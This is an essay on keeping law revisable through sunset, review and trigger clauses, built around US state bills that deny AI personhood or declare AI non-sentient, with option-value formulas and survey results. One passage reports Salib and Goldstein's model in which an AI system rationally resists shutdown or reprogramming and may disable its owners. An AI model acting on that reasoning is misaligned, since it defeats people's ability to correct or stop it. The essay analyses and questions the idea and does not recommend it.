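# Sunset clauses and other ways to keep law revisable when the moral question is unsettled

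## What it means for a law to be revisable

Legislatures sometimes have to make law on moral questions that neither evidence nor argument has settled, such as those about capital punishment, assisted dying, human cloning and the treatment of animals. They now face such questions about artificial intelligence too. Several US states have passed laws declaring that AI systems are not persons, and some bills add that such systems cannot be conscious. A legislature that must act before it knows the answer can still decide how hard it will be to change the law later. The best-known device for this is the sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature acts to continue it.

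The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, sponsored by Representative Claggett, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". The bill, which the Ohio House of Representatives still listed as in committee in April 2026, has no expiry date and does not require anyone to review the declaration later. Suppose it were amended so that the declaration lapsed after ten years unless the General Assembly renewed it. The declaration would have the same legal force for those ten years, but the amendment would change who must pass a new bill to get their way afterwards. Under the original text, people who have come to doubt the declaration must find a sponsor, get a repeal bill out of committee, pass it in both houses and win the governor's signature. Under the amended text, people who want to keep the declaration must do all this for a renewal bill,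 and their opponents need only block it at one stage.

No ordinary statute is permanent in the strict sense, since a legislature can always repeal it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that permanent and temporary laws differ formally only in whether they continue or lapse when the legislature does nothing. This default matters a good deal because blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a law. Frazier gives an example in *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*. Truck drivers must set out warning triangles around a parked truck, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do it. He argues that markers built into the truck would work as well, yet the rule persists. The practical question about any law is therefore who must act to change it, and how hard that will be for them.

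### The tools

A sunset clause moves the burden to the law's supporters, who must act to keep the law in force. UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause* gives the usual reason for one, which is that Parliament should have the chance to decide on the law's merits again after a fixed period. The default on lapse, the legal position that takes over if nobody acts, needs as much care as the date. If a drafter put the ten-year limit only on the Ohio bill's declaration, very little would change when the declaration lapsed, because the next subsection separately forbids anyone to consider an AI system conscious or self-aware.

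A review clause requires somebody to evaluate a law by a set date but leaves the law in force whatever the evaluation finds. For example, Ohio could require its auditor to report by 2032 on the evidence about AI sentience. Even if the auditor concluded that the declaration was wrong, it would stand until the legislature passed a bill to change it. Drafters can combine a review clause with a sunset clause. According to the UK Government's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013), British ministers may include sunset and review provisions in secondary legislation, covering all or part of a measure, and may require the reviewer to consider whether the measure's objectives are still appropriate.

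Both of those depend on dates, while a trigger depends on an event. It is a condition written into a law that, once met, starts a review or changes what the law requires. For instance, a statute might order a new inquiry as soon as a named scientific body reported signs of feeling in an AI system.

A legislature can give a minister, agency or commission a delegated power to amend part of a law without a new statute. Section 5 of the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 lets the Secretary of State add invertebrates of any kind to the Act's definition of "animal", provided both Houses of Parliament approve the draft regulations. The minister may use this power to add animals but not to remove them. British lawyers call a power to amend or repeal an Act by regulation a Henry VIII clause, after the king's supposed preference for ruling by proclamation. UK Parliament's *Henry VIII clauses*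 explains that a Lords committee pays particular attention to such clauses because they shift power to the executive.

A sunrise clause delays a law's start until certain conditions are met. Frazier suggests a checklist for AI laws that would include whether the enforcing agency has staff and money. The term is easy to confuse with sunrise review, a study that some states require before they begin to regulate an occupation. Pelegrin's *Sunset Review* describes Colorado's version, and Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015) counts twelve states with sunrise review.

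Entrenchment makes a law harder to repeal than an ordinary statute, for example by a supermajority rule or a constitutional provision. It usually works against the tools above, but it can also force lawmakers to reconsider a decision. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so Congress must vote again to continue the funding, and it cannot lift that limit by ordinary statute. Regulators use the term adaptive regulation for a scheme that combines several of these tools so that it gathers evidence and changes in response.

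### What a legislature may be unsure of

Which tool helps depends on the kind of doubt. One kind is empirical, such as doubt about whether a system feels anything. British lawmakers faced the same question about octopuses and crabs. In a memorandum on the sentience bill, published by UK Parliament, the government cited scientific uncertainty about both groups and asked for the delegated power so that ministers could respond if substantive evidence emerged. *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates* (2023) cites experiments on how hermit crabs trade off pain against other needs, and others in which drugs for human anxiety altered anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish. Parliament considered such work and, as a result, put both groups into the Act itself.

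Even if we knew that the system feels something, we could still doubt whether that matters morally, and how much. This is a question about moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. Two legislators may agree that a crab feels pain but disagree about whether a cook may boil it alive, and further experiments on crabs might not resolve their disagreement. Deep moral uncertainty exists when people have neither agreed probabilities nor an agreed way to settle such a dispute.

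There is also political doubt about whether anyone will act on the answer. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which punishes cruelty in England and Wales, gives ministers a delegated power to extend it to invertebrates, as the government's memorandum noted. Parliament recognised crabs and octopuses as sentient in 2022, but in December 2023 *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates* still discussed whether it was time to extend the 2006 Act's definition of an animal to include them. Ministers had the evidence and the power to make this change but had not made it.

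Triggers and delegated powers suit empirical doubt because they let the law change in response to findings. They help much less with moral doubt, because nobody can specify what measurement would meet the condition. In that case, a new vote may be the most a statute can provide. Political doubt is a reason against any tool whose final step depends on someone who may prefer not to act.

Moral status also differs from legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies are legal persons though nobody supposes they suffer, and Britain recognises octopuses as sentient without making them legal persons. The Ohio General Assembly's bill deals with both in adjoining subsections, and also bars AI systems from owning property, marrying and serving as company directors. Claggett told News From The States that courts must hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody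 hid behind". That supports the ban on personhood and the bill's liability rules, but not the declaration about sentience, because a court can hold an owner liable for what a sentient creature does, as courts do with dogs. Claggett's other ground is that humanity bears the image of God and a synthetic intelligence does not, and Ohioans may reasonably disagree about that for the foreseeable future.

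The same bill contains a third sort of rule, which requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over AI systems that could affect human welfare. This duty belongs to AI control law, which aims to keep AI systems and their developers under human direction. If the duty expired, people would lose a safeguard, so an expiry date that suits the declaration about sentience may not suit the oversight duty.

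### Temporary law before and after the word "sunset"

Laws had expiry dates long before the term "sunset clause" existed. Gersen reports that by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures in America had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws. In 1811 the British House of Commons ordered that every temporary law state its precise duration in its title and in a separate clause at the end, and it still has a version of this rule.

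Hamilton (1787) made the classic argument for the device in *The Federalist 26*, one of the essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Many Americans feared a standing army in peacetime, and two states had declared that armies "ought not" to be kept up when there was no war. Hamilton thought such a declaration worthless, since a legislature that wanted an army would treat it as advice. The proposed Constitution instead limited army funding to two years at a time. Members of Congress would have to debate the army again at least every two years and take "a formal vote in the face of their constituents", and the opposition party would alert the public.

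Gersen finds the argument plausible but unproven. If a policy is plainly against the public interest, it is unclear why a later Congress would not repeal it, and legislators may pass a temporary law more easily or scrutinise its renewal less closely. Still, Hamilton's contrast is relevant to any statute that states a moral position. The two states' declarations left the matter to later officeholders, whereas the funding limit made them answer for it in public.

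Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and every law therefore expires after nineteen years. Madison replied that nobody can say where one generation stops and the next begins, and that each changeover would encourage factions.

Madison did want dates on particular laws. That May he had moved to limit the duration of the Impost Act, the first federal tariff, and The Augusta Chronicle's *Proceedings of Congress* preserves the debate. His supporters argued that a president who liked the revenue could veto a repeal bill and, with one third of the Senate behind him, defeat a majority of both houses. If the act had an expiry date, they said, a bare majority of the House could end the tax by declining to renew it. Mr. White added that the bill probably contained mistakes that only experience would reveal. Opponents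 worried that creditors would lose their remaining confidence in the Union if the fund meant to repay the public debt might end in a few years.

Madison got his expiry clause. Section 6 of the U.S. Congress' *An Act for laying a Duty on Goods, Wares, and Merchandises imported* would have kept the tariff in force until 1 June 1796 and then to the end of the next session, which gave members time to act. But in August 1790, thirteen months after the Act became law, Congress repealed it and set new duties to run until the government had paid off the debts they secured. The new duties would expire on an event instead of a date, an early example of a trigger, and the creditors had their assurance. Madison's clause could not prevent this, because Congress could replace the clause whenever it had the votes.

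An expiry date in a law does not prove that the legislators who passed it were in doubt. The Sedition Act of 1798 expired at the end of John Adams's presidency, but Baugus and Bose do not count it as a sunset law in the modern sense because nobody intended to renew it.

The modern sense of "sunset law" dates from Colorado, where Governor Richard Lamm signed the nation's first sunset bill on 22 April 1976, according to Licata's magazine article *Sunset laws* (February 1977). The law scheduled 39 licensing and regulatory bodies, for trades from barbers to hearing-aid dealers, to end over six years unless the legislature voted to continue them. Before each vote, the agency had to show at public hearings that the public needed it. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, conceived the law, and a Denver lawyer named Craig Barnes coined the term. The political scientist Theodore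 Lowi later remarked that Common Cause had taken the idea from his proposal for a "tenure of statutes" act and given it a better name. By 1982, 36 states had some version of a sunset law, with mixed results, according to McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002).

Colorado still runs the process. Under the current terms in the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process* (2026), a new agency can run for up to ten years and a renewed one for up to fifteen, with a year to wind up if no bill passes to renew it. According to Pelegrin, reviewers ask whether the public needs the regulation and whether it is the least restrictive that would meet that need. Those questions are at least partly factual. A legislature reviewing a declaration about who can suffer has no such standard, which is a reason for caution about using the method there.

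### The order of a drafter's questions

A drafter facing an unsettled moral question should first identify what in the bill will be hard to undo, because a clause that a later legislature can easily reverse may need no special treatment. The drafter should then estimate what economists call option value, the extra value of a choice that can still be changed after something new is learned, and weigh it against the harm of leaving people unsure what the law will be. The drafter should choose a tool only after taking these steps, and should match it to the kind of doubt and to whoever would have to act.

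A sunset clause needs safeguards. Organised interests may influence a renewal in their favour, which is known as capture. A busy legislature may let a good law lapse or extend a bad one without debate. A later majority may also remove the clause, as Congress did with Madison's.

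## Finding what a bill makes hard to undo: the bans on AI personhood

Exclusion statutes like the Ohio bill bar AI systems from legal personhood, declare them non-sentient, or do both. Some also forbid particular acts, such as marrying an AI system or making one a company director. A drafter needs to read these clauses separately, because the effects that remain after repeal would differ from clause to clause.

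### What the texts do

Idaho passed the first exclusion statute in 2022. It denies personhood to "environmental elements", AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, and contains nothing about consciousness. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the idea to the farming industry, which worried about rights for livestock. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, conceded that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhumans and called her bill "proactive". Her first draft covered all "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably included human beings and companies. She replaced it within a week.

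North Dakota's 2023 bill began as a similar prohibition that would also have denied personhood to corporations. Legislators then replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" for the state's code. Liebman does not count the result as a ban, since such a definition only governs how courts read the word in other statutes.

Utah's 2024 law is more thorough. It bars any "governmental entity" from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI or in ten other categories, including bodies of water and weather. "Governmental entity" covers courts, local councils, many agencies and the legislature itself. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other legal person, so it rules out giving any of them a company's legal status as well as a human being's. Tony Rost, who directs the organisation The Harder Problem, notes in The Regulatory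 Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list and definitions. He adds that legislators in most of these states never debated AI consciousness on its own terms.

Other bills deal only with AI and make a factual claim about it. The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1746* and the Missouri Senate's nearly identical *Senate Bill No. 859* share most of their wording with Ohio's bill. All three declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. Their definition of AI covers any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, however people classify it, so the declaration would apply to systems that nobody has built yet. The bills also define "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviours that no human programmed, so the drafters evidently foresaw that a system might develop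 traits its makers did not intend. But the bills never use the term after defining it, and no clause provides for such traits.

Missouri's bills also contain Ohio's bans on marriage, corporate office and owning property. The two states' texts differ on when a court may make a subsidiary's parent company pay damages. Missouri's bills allow this if, for instance, the parent deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to escape damages. The sponsor of Ohio's bill wants to hold humans responsible, but the bill's default is that the parent owes nothing on this ground unless the injured person proves one of the listed abuses.

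AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four enacted laws as of September, the latest in Tennessee. Oklahoma's bill, which had passed the state's House in March, was not on the list. In late November, the Ohio General Assembly's page for *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* still showed the bill in committee. It will die with the two-year session at the end of December unless both houses act, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported that AI legislation was unlikely to pass in time. Sponsors can try again in a later session, and Missouri's 2026 bills had a forerunner in the previous one, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462*.

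| State | What the measure does about AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state code | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids courts, agencies and the legislature to grant or recognise personhood | Enacted 2024 |
| Tennessee | Denies personhood | Enacted 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2, March 2026; not law by September |
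| Ohio | Would deny personhood, declare non-sentience and forbid particular acts | In House committee, late November 2026 |
| Missouri | Would do the same as Ohio's bill | Not law by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Would have denied all legal rights, declared non-sentience and barred marriage | Not law by September 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would deny personhood and stop people using AI as a shield from criminal liability | Proposed September 2026 |

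James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that the Kentucky proposal comes from Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat. Liebman describes the Idaho and Utah sponsors as very conservative Republicans, so legislators in both parties now share the worry about liability.

Published counts of these measures differ. Rost counts at least nine states, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of a longer study, counts twelve. The higher count includes bills with "related provisions" as well as outright bans and declarations. The longer study may be *Denying Personhood to AI*, by Smith, Caviola and Alexander, dated 25 May 2026, which *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists. AI Frontiers also counts twelve and includes Wisconsin, which is missing from Rost's list. Sources also disagree on how many bans are in force, since AI Frontiers includes North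 Dakota and Liebman does not. AI Frontiers describes all four enacted laws as bans on personhood, and finds the declarations of non-sentience in bills from Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin.

### How permanent a ban would be

Idaho's House passed its ban by 50 votes to 17 and its Senate by 30 to 5, and simple majorities could repeal it. Rost writes that every one of these bans closes the question of AI personhood "permanently", which is wrong as a statement about legal force. A later legislature could also keep the ban and make an exception to it, for example by passing an Act that let AI systems hold insurance, because courts generally follow the later and more specific statute. The legislature would be wise to mention the ban expressly in that Act, because both Idaho and Utah apply theirs "notwithstanding" other law.

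Rost's claim is stronger as a prediction about politics. Utah's Senate passed its ban by 19 votes to 6 without debate, and only two members of Oklahoma's House voted against theirs. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, these bills have met virtually no organised opposition. AI systems cannot vote or lobby, and few people would make a political effort on their behalf. A ban could therefore stay in force for decades after most legislators stopped believing in it, because repeal would be nobody's priority.

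Utah's law comes closest to an attempt at permanence because it restrains the legislature as well as the courts. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which litigates on behalf of animals, challenged it in January 2025 under four clauses of the state constitution, including the separation of powers and open courts clauses. In a later brief, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued that the 2024 legislature had tried to "forever bar" judges and all future legislatures from recognising nonhuman persons. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the group lacked standing to sue and that the dispute was a political question. Rost calls the case pending, but Liebman records that the trial court dismissed it in May 2025 as non-justiciable, meaning the court could not properly decide it. The dismissal left open whether the law binds later legislatures.

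British and American courts have long held that one legislature cannot bind the next by ordinary statute. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule attacked this rule in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They argued that nothing in the US Constitution forbids Congress to entrench a statute, and that legislatures already bind their successors in ways everyone accepts, for instance by borrowing money. In their view, entrenchment is useful to a government that wants others to rely on its promises.

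The law professors John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a majority keep governing after voters had removed it. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argued that same year that entrenchment is acceptable only when lawmakers adopt it by the same supermajority they require for its repeal, as with constitutional amendments.

The critics' argument is stronger where the moral question is unsettled. A lender needs to know that the next government will repay, but a legislature that doubts its own answer has little reason to promise never to change it. Even on Posner and Vermeule's view, Utah's ban would not be permanent, because the Act forbids the legislature to grant personhood but does not forbid it to repeal the Act. A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo, because in Utah both passing and reversing one require two thirds of each house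 and then a majority of voters.

A ban's immediate effect is to limit judges. AI systems have no legal rights now, so AI Frontiers concludes that these laws mainly stop courts from recognising AI personhood. Courts might otherwise do so by analogy with corporations. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, argues that existing cases on corporate rights could support a claim to AI personhood. But judges have shown little willingness to extend personhood themselves. Liebman cites courts in New York, Oregon and Connecticut that told animal advocates to take their case to the legislature. Where judges already defer to legislatures, a ban would change little in the near future.

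Rost fears a wider effect on institutions and cites the Dickey Amendment as an example. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The text did not forbid research, but Rost reports that research funding fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. The percentage fits the CDC's own spending on gun injuries, not all American research on guns. The 24 years is about right if it runs to the 2020 budget, in which Congress set aside new money for gun research.

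The comparison with the Dickey Amendment is still weaker than it looks. In 1996 Congress also cut $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, roughly what the agency had been spending on gun research, so officials were responding to the lost money as well as to the signal the amendment sent. Rost concedes that the AI bills do not restrict research money. Rost would also add a ten-year sunset clause to the AI bills, but the Dickey Amendment was a rider to an annual spending bill, and it discouraged researchers for two decades because Congress renewed it every year.

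If an AI system can suffer, repealing a law cannot undo what the system suffered while the law was in force. How much an exclusion statute would contribute to that suffering depends on the clause. A ban on personhood leaves room for other protections. During Utah's debate, Representative Norm Thurston pointed out that the state already has ways to ensure humane treatment of animals without giving them the rights of a person, and a legislature could protect AI systems the same way. The Nonhuman Rights Project reads Utah's law more broadly, as barring any legal right for a nonhuman, which would leave less room. Ohio's declaration would be a bigger obstacle than a ban on personhood, because a law against cruelty to AI systems makes no sense in a state that officially holds that none of them can feel anything. A drafter who could soften only one of the two should therefore choose the declaration.

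### Why granting status may be harder to undo

Nichols defended her law by arguing that the alternative would be hard to reverse. *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, from Bloomberg Law, quotes her as saying, "Once the monster becomes the master, it is very difficult to switch that back." A legislature that has denied AI systems a status can grant it the following year, but one that has granted the status and regrets it may find that the grant itself has created opponents of repeal.

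Suppose a state let AI systems own property. Ten years later, they might hold bank accounts, companies and debts, and many people would have contracts with them. A repeal bill would have to settle who got the assets, and the state might have to pay compensation if courts treated the systems as persons under the US Constitution. The right to vote would be even harder to undo. AI Frontiers points out that one company could copy a system into a very large number of digital voters. Those voters could then help defeat any attempt to take the vote away.

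*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the fictional personhood of companies, which states have wide discretion to confer, from the personhood of beings entitled to fundamental rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a state can wrongly block a natural person's access to rights but "cannot unmake personhood". On this account, a legislature could try out a company-like status for AI systems and later withdraw it, but could not do the same with natural personhood.

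Even a legal status like a company's can be hard to withdraw. In the Dartmouth College case of 1819, the US Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite a college's charter, because the charter was a contract. States responded by reserving the power to amend the charters they granted. Utah's constitution forbids any law that irrevocably grants a "franchise, privilege or immunity". The Nonhuman Rights Project invoked that clause against the state's ban on AI personhood, but the clause applies more naturally to a law that grants rights to AI systems than to one that refuses them. Any state that experiments with AI personhood could likewise reserve the power to amend what it grants.

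In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic takes a similar view of the asymmetry. It expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it treats granting them irrevocable high-stakes power as a much larger step, one that calls for extreme caution and that it wants to avoid for now where possible. Anthropic has an interest in keeping control of the product it sells, but the distinction between widening permissions and giving up the power to withdraw them is sound.

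The asymmetry has limits, because denying status creates beneficiaries too. AI companies have built their businesses on owning their systems, and they can afford lobbyists. The asymmetry is greatest for votes and property, which give their holders the means to resist repeal, and slight for a rule against cruelty, which gives an AI system neither money nor influence.

### Accountability, safety and the case for waiting

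Most sponsors' main practical reason for a ban is accountability. Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told SAN (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*) that he wanted to act early so that companies could not blame the AI for accidents. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told the same outlet that if programs were legal persons, the people who built them might be able to argue that they themselves were not responsible. In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) respond to the comparison with companies by arguing that corporate personhood works because accountable human beings stand behind it.

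The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has joined this side. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration, quoted in *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, opposes legal personhood for AI and adds that AI systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". A companion principle forbids using AI as a liability shield. The design rule answers the most serious moral objection to a ban, because a ban wrongs no one if nobody builds a system that deserves personhood. But the rule works only if developers can tell when they are about to build such a system, and the post warns that sentience might emerge without anyone intending it.

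Opponents of the bans share the concern about accountability but doubt that it requires a ban. A state can make owners pay for the harm their systems do without mentioning personhood in the statute. AI Frontiers adds that when an autonomous agent causes harm, it may be hard to prove that any particular human was at fault, but a system with its own assets could still be made to pay. The sponsors can fairly reply that a company could give its AI subsidiary very little money and leave victims with only the subsidiary to sue. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told SAN that one legal person can own another, and that whether liability reaches the owner depends on matters such as whether the two kept up the corporate formalities. The best answer is a rule on capital and insurance, which a legislature could adopt with or without a ban.

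Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a different case for rights, based on human survival. Their argument concerns AI systems that are at least as capable as people and can pursue long-term plans, whether or not the systems are conscious. If such a system's goals only partly match those of the company that owns it, the company will want to shut it down or reprogram it, because a closer match would be worth more. The system has reason to resist, since either outcome would keep it from achieving its goals. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did so.

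Contracts might help, they argue, but legal duties alone or a right not to be shut down would not. A system that already expects to be shut down has little more to fear from punishment, and humans could not credibly promise to respect the right as the systems grew more powerful. Under a contract, humans could offer computing power, for example, in return for a cure for a disease. Each exchange would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off, and the prospect of many more would eventually be worth more to each side than a successful attack. For this to work, AI systems would need to own what they earned and be able to sue.

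This argument rests on a formal model, and the paper accepts that rights of this kind would not rule out catastrophe. The model assumes that humans will still have something worth buying and that a powerful system could not just take it. But it shows that the clauses of Ohio's bill would have different consequences. The declaration of non-sentience is irrelevant to the model, which does not depend on whether AI systems can feel, but the clauses against owning property and bearing liability would block the proposal altogether.

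The proposal also conflicts with keeping every grant revocable. An AI system that expects the next legislature to confiscate its earnings has less reason to trade and more reason to fight. Opponents of an expiry date for the 1789 tariff similarly argued that the Union's creditors might lose confidence if the fund meant to repay them could lapse. A legislature that adopted Salib and Goldstein's scheme would have to give up some of its power to correct a mistake, so that the rights were secure enough for AI systems to rely on. That is a strong reason not to adopt the scheme before there is better evidence that such systems would keep their bargains.

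AI Frontiers and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* both argue that legislatures should pass no general law on AI personhood for now. Neither argues that today's language models should be persons, and both doubt that a legislature can settle what consciousness is. AI systems have no rights under existing law, so a state that waits grants them none, as long as its courts continue to leave the matter to the legislature. Where granting a particular right would be dangerous and hard to reverse, AI Frontiers suggests banning only that right, such as the right to vote. A legislature could pass such a ban without taking any position on whether an AI system can feel.

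## Estimating what it is worth to keep the question open

Opponents of a general law on AI personhood want legislatures to wait, while some critics of the bills would accept them with an expiry date. Both positions assume that legislators will know more later and that there is value now in keeping the ability to act on what they learn. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value that ability for decisions about forests and wild land.

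### Choosing before and after learning

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. The planners could build the road later, but once they built it they could not bring the forests back. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain future value with its average will choose the irreversible course too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

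Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, tackled the same problem that year, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. In the first period an owner either develops a piece of land or preserves it, and development is permanent. By the start of the second period the owner knows what each use of the land is worth, and can choose again if the land is still undeveloped. The option value is then:

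option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

P and D are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E is the probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the owner's expected benefit from choosing after learning, and the second is the expected benefit from the best choice fixed in advance. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns something can ignore it. Fisher concedes that leaving learning out of the calculation may seem irrational, and adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done so.

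The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for a forest. An owner who waits in the first period and clears the land in the second gets 140 in total. Keeping the forest in both periods brings 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. If these two outcomes are equally likely, an owner who had to fix the second-period choice in advance would keep the forest, for an average of 190. An owner who could choose after learning the forest's value would keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, for an average of 230. The option value is the difference between these averages, 40.

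A positive option value is not enough to justify waiting. Suppose that clearing the forest at once would bring 210. An analyst who ignores learning values waiting at 190 and clears the forest. With learning included, waiting is worth 230, so the owner should wait. But if clearing at once would bring 250, the owner should clear the forest, even though the option value is still 40. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the general rule that acting now is right only when it is worth more than the full value of waiting, including the option value.

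Option value is zero if the owner will learn nothing before the second period, because choosing later is then no better than choosing now. It is also zero if no finding would change the choice. For example, if the poor forest were worth 150 instead of 60, the owner would keep the forest either way.

Few researchers have measured option value in practice, and their results differ. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three quarters of what respondents would pay for the improvement. Drafters therefore can't assume that a law's option value is large just because the moral question is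 important.

### A formula for a sunset clause

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, argues that it often makes sense to pay a premium to keep one's options while new information comes in, and finds this idea implicit in American statutes such as the National Environmental Policy Act. A sunset clause is a premium of this kind. But a statute is not like a road through a forest, because a legislature can repeal a permanent law. The value of a sunset clause therefore depends on how much it raises the chance that legislators will correct a mistake, and on what it costs when the law was right. A simple formula puts these together:

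net gain = p × q × (s − r) × L − (1 − p) × e × M − c

The values below are illustrative. Only the relative sizes of L, M and c matter, so the units can be anything that measures harm.

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the law is morally mistaken | 0.25 |
| q | Chance that evidence shows the mistake by the expiry date | 0.4 |
| s | Chance that legislators then correct it, with a sunset clause | 0.6 |
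| r | Chance that they then correct it, without one | 0.1 |
| L | Loss from an uncorrected mistake | 100 |
| e | Chance that a sound law lapses by accident | 0.05 |
| M | Harm from that lapse | 60 |
| c | Cost of the renewal process | 1 |

The chance that the law is mistaken and that evidence shows this in time is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. In that case the sunset clause raises the chance of correction by 0.5, which saves on average 50 of the 100 at stake, so the first term is 0.1 × 50, or 5. The chance that the law is sound is 0.75, and a sound law has a 0.05 chance of lapsing by accident, which would lose 60, so the second term is 0.75 × 0.05 × 60, or 2.25. Subtracting the second term and 1 for renewal from the first term leaves a net gain of 1.75 from the sunset clause.

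If accidental lapse is twice as likely (e = 0.10), the second term doubles to 4.5 and the sunset clause produces a net loss of 0.5. A small change in how reliably the legislature handles renewals can therefore reverse the answer, even if nobody's view of the moral question changes.

The result is also sensitive to q.

| Chance that evidence arrives in time (q) | Net gain if e = 0.05 | Net gain if e = 0.10 |
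|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.25 | −5.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.75 | −3.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 4.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 6.75 | 4.50 |

The clause breaks even when q is 0.26 in the first column of results and 0.44 in the second. It has only drawbacks when q is zero, because nobody learns anything, or when s equals r, as it would if legislators were going to renew the law whatever the evidence showed. The forest owner's option was worthless in the same two situations.

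A legislature can also raise q by paying for research. With the original inputs, raising q from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 2.5 to the net gain, so the research is worth funding if it costs less than 2.5. A sunset clause is worth less when nobody is studying the question.

The inputs will differ between clauses of the same bill. The harm from a lapse, M, could be large for a duty to keep dangerous AI systems under control. It is probably small for a ban on AI personhood, since courts have so far left such questions to legislatures and a lapse would not by itself give an AI system any rights. With M at 5 instead of 60, the clause gains about 3.8 if e is 0.05 and 3.6 if e is 0.10, so accidental lapse hardly matters.

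The same formula works for a review clause, where e is zero because the clause cannot cause a lapse. Suppose a review also costs 1 but raises the chance of correction only to 0.3, because legislators can ignore it. Its net gain is then 1.0. The sunset clause does better than this when accidental lapse is unlikely, and worse otherwise.

The formula is incomplete. L covers only the harm after the expiry date, since a sunset clause doesn't reduce the harm before it. The formula would need another negative term for the risk that misleading evidence persuades legislators to drop a sound law. A drafter would also have to add to c the burden on people who must plan around a law that may expire.

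### What a survey can supply

Past renewals and repeals offer some guide to s, r and e. We have no such record for p and q on the question of AI sentience, and the nearest substitute is to ask people who know the technology. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one sees or hears things and can feel pleasure or pain.

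Invitations reached 9,407 researchers chosen at random from a list of people who had published in 2022 at leading machine-learning conferences or in one leading journal. Of these, 6.2 percent took part, and each received the equivalent of $50. The emails mentioned AI but not the survey's subject, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to volunteer. But with so few replies, the people who answered may still differ from those who did not.

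Some respondents estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a given date. The researchers' median estimates were 1 percent by the time of the survey, 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. The public's were 5, 30 and 60 percent. Other respondents named the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the median year for a 50 percent chance was 2050 in both groups. This version of the question had no "never" option, which may have made the dates too early. When asked directly, the researchers gave a median chance of 10 percent that no AI system would ever have subjective experience, and the public gave 25 percent.

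Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The researchers' average for 2024 was 12 percent, far above their median of 1 percent, because a minority thought it quite likely that such systems already existed. Their average for 2034 was 34 percent.

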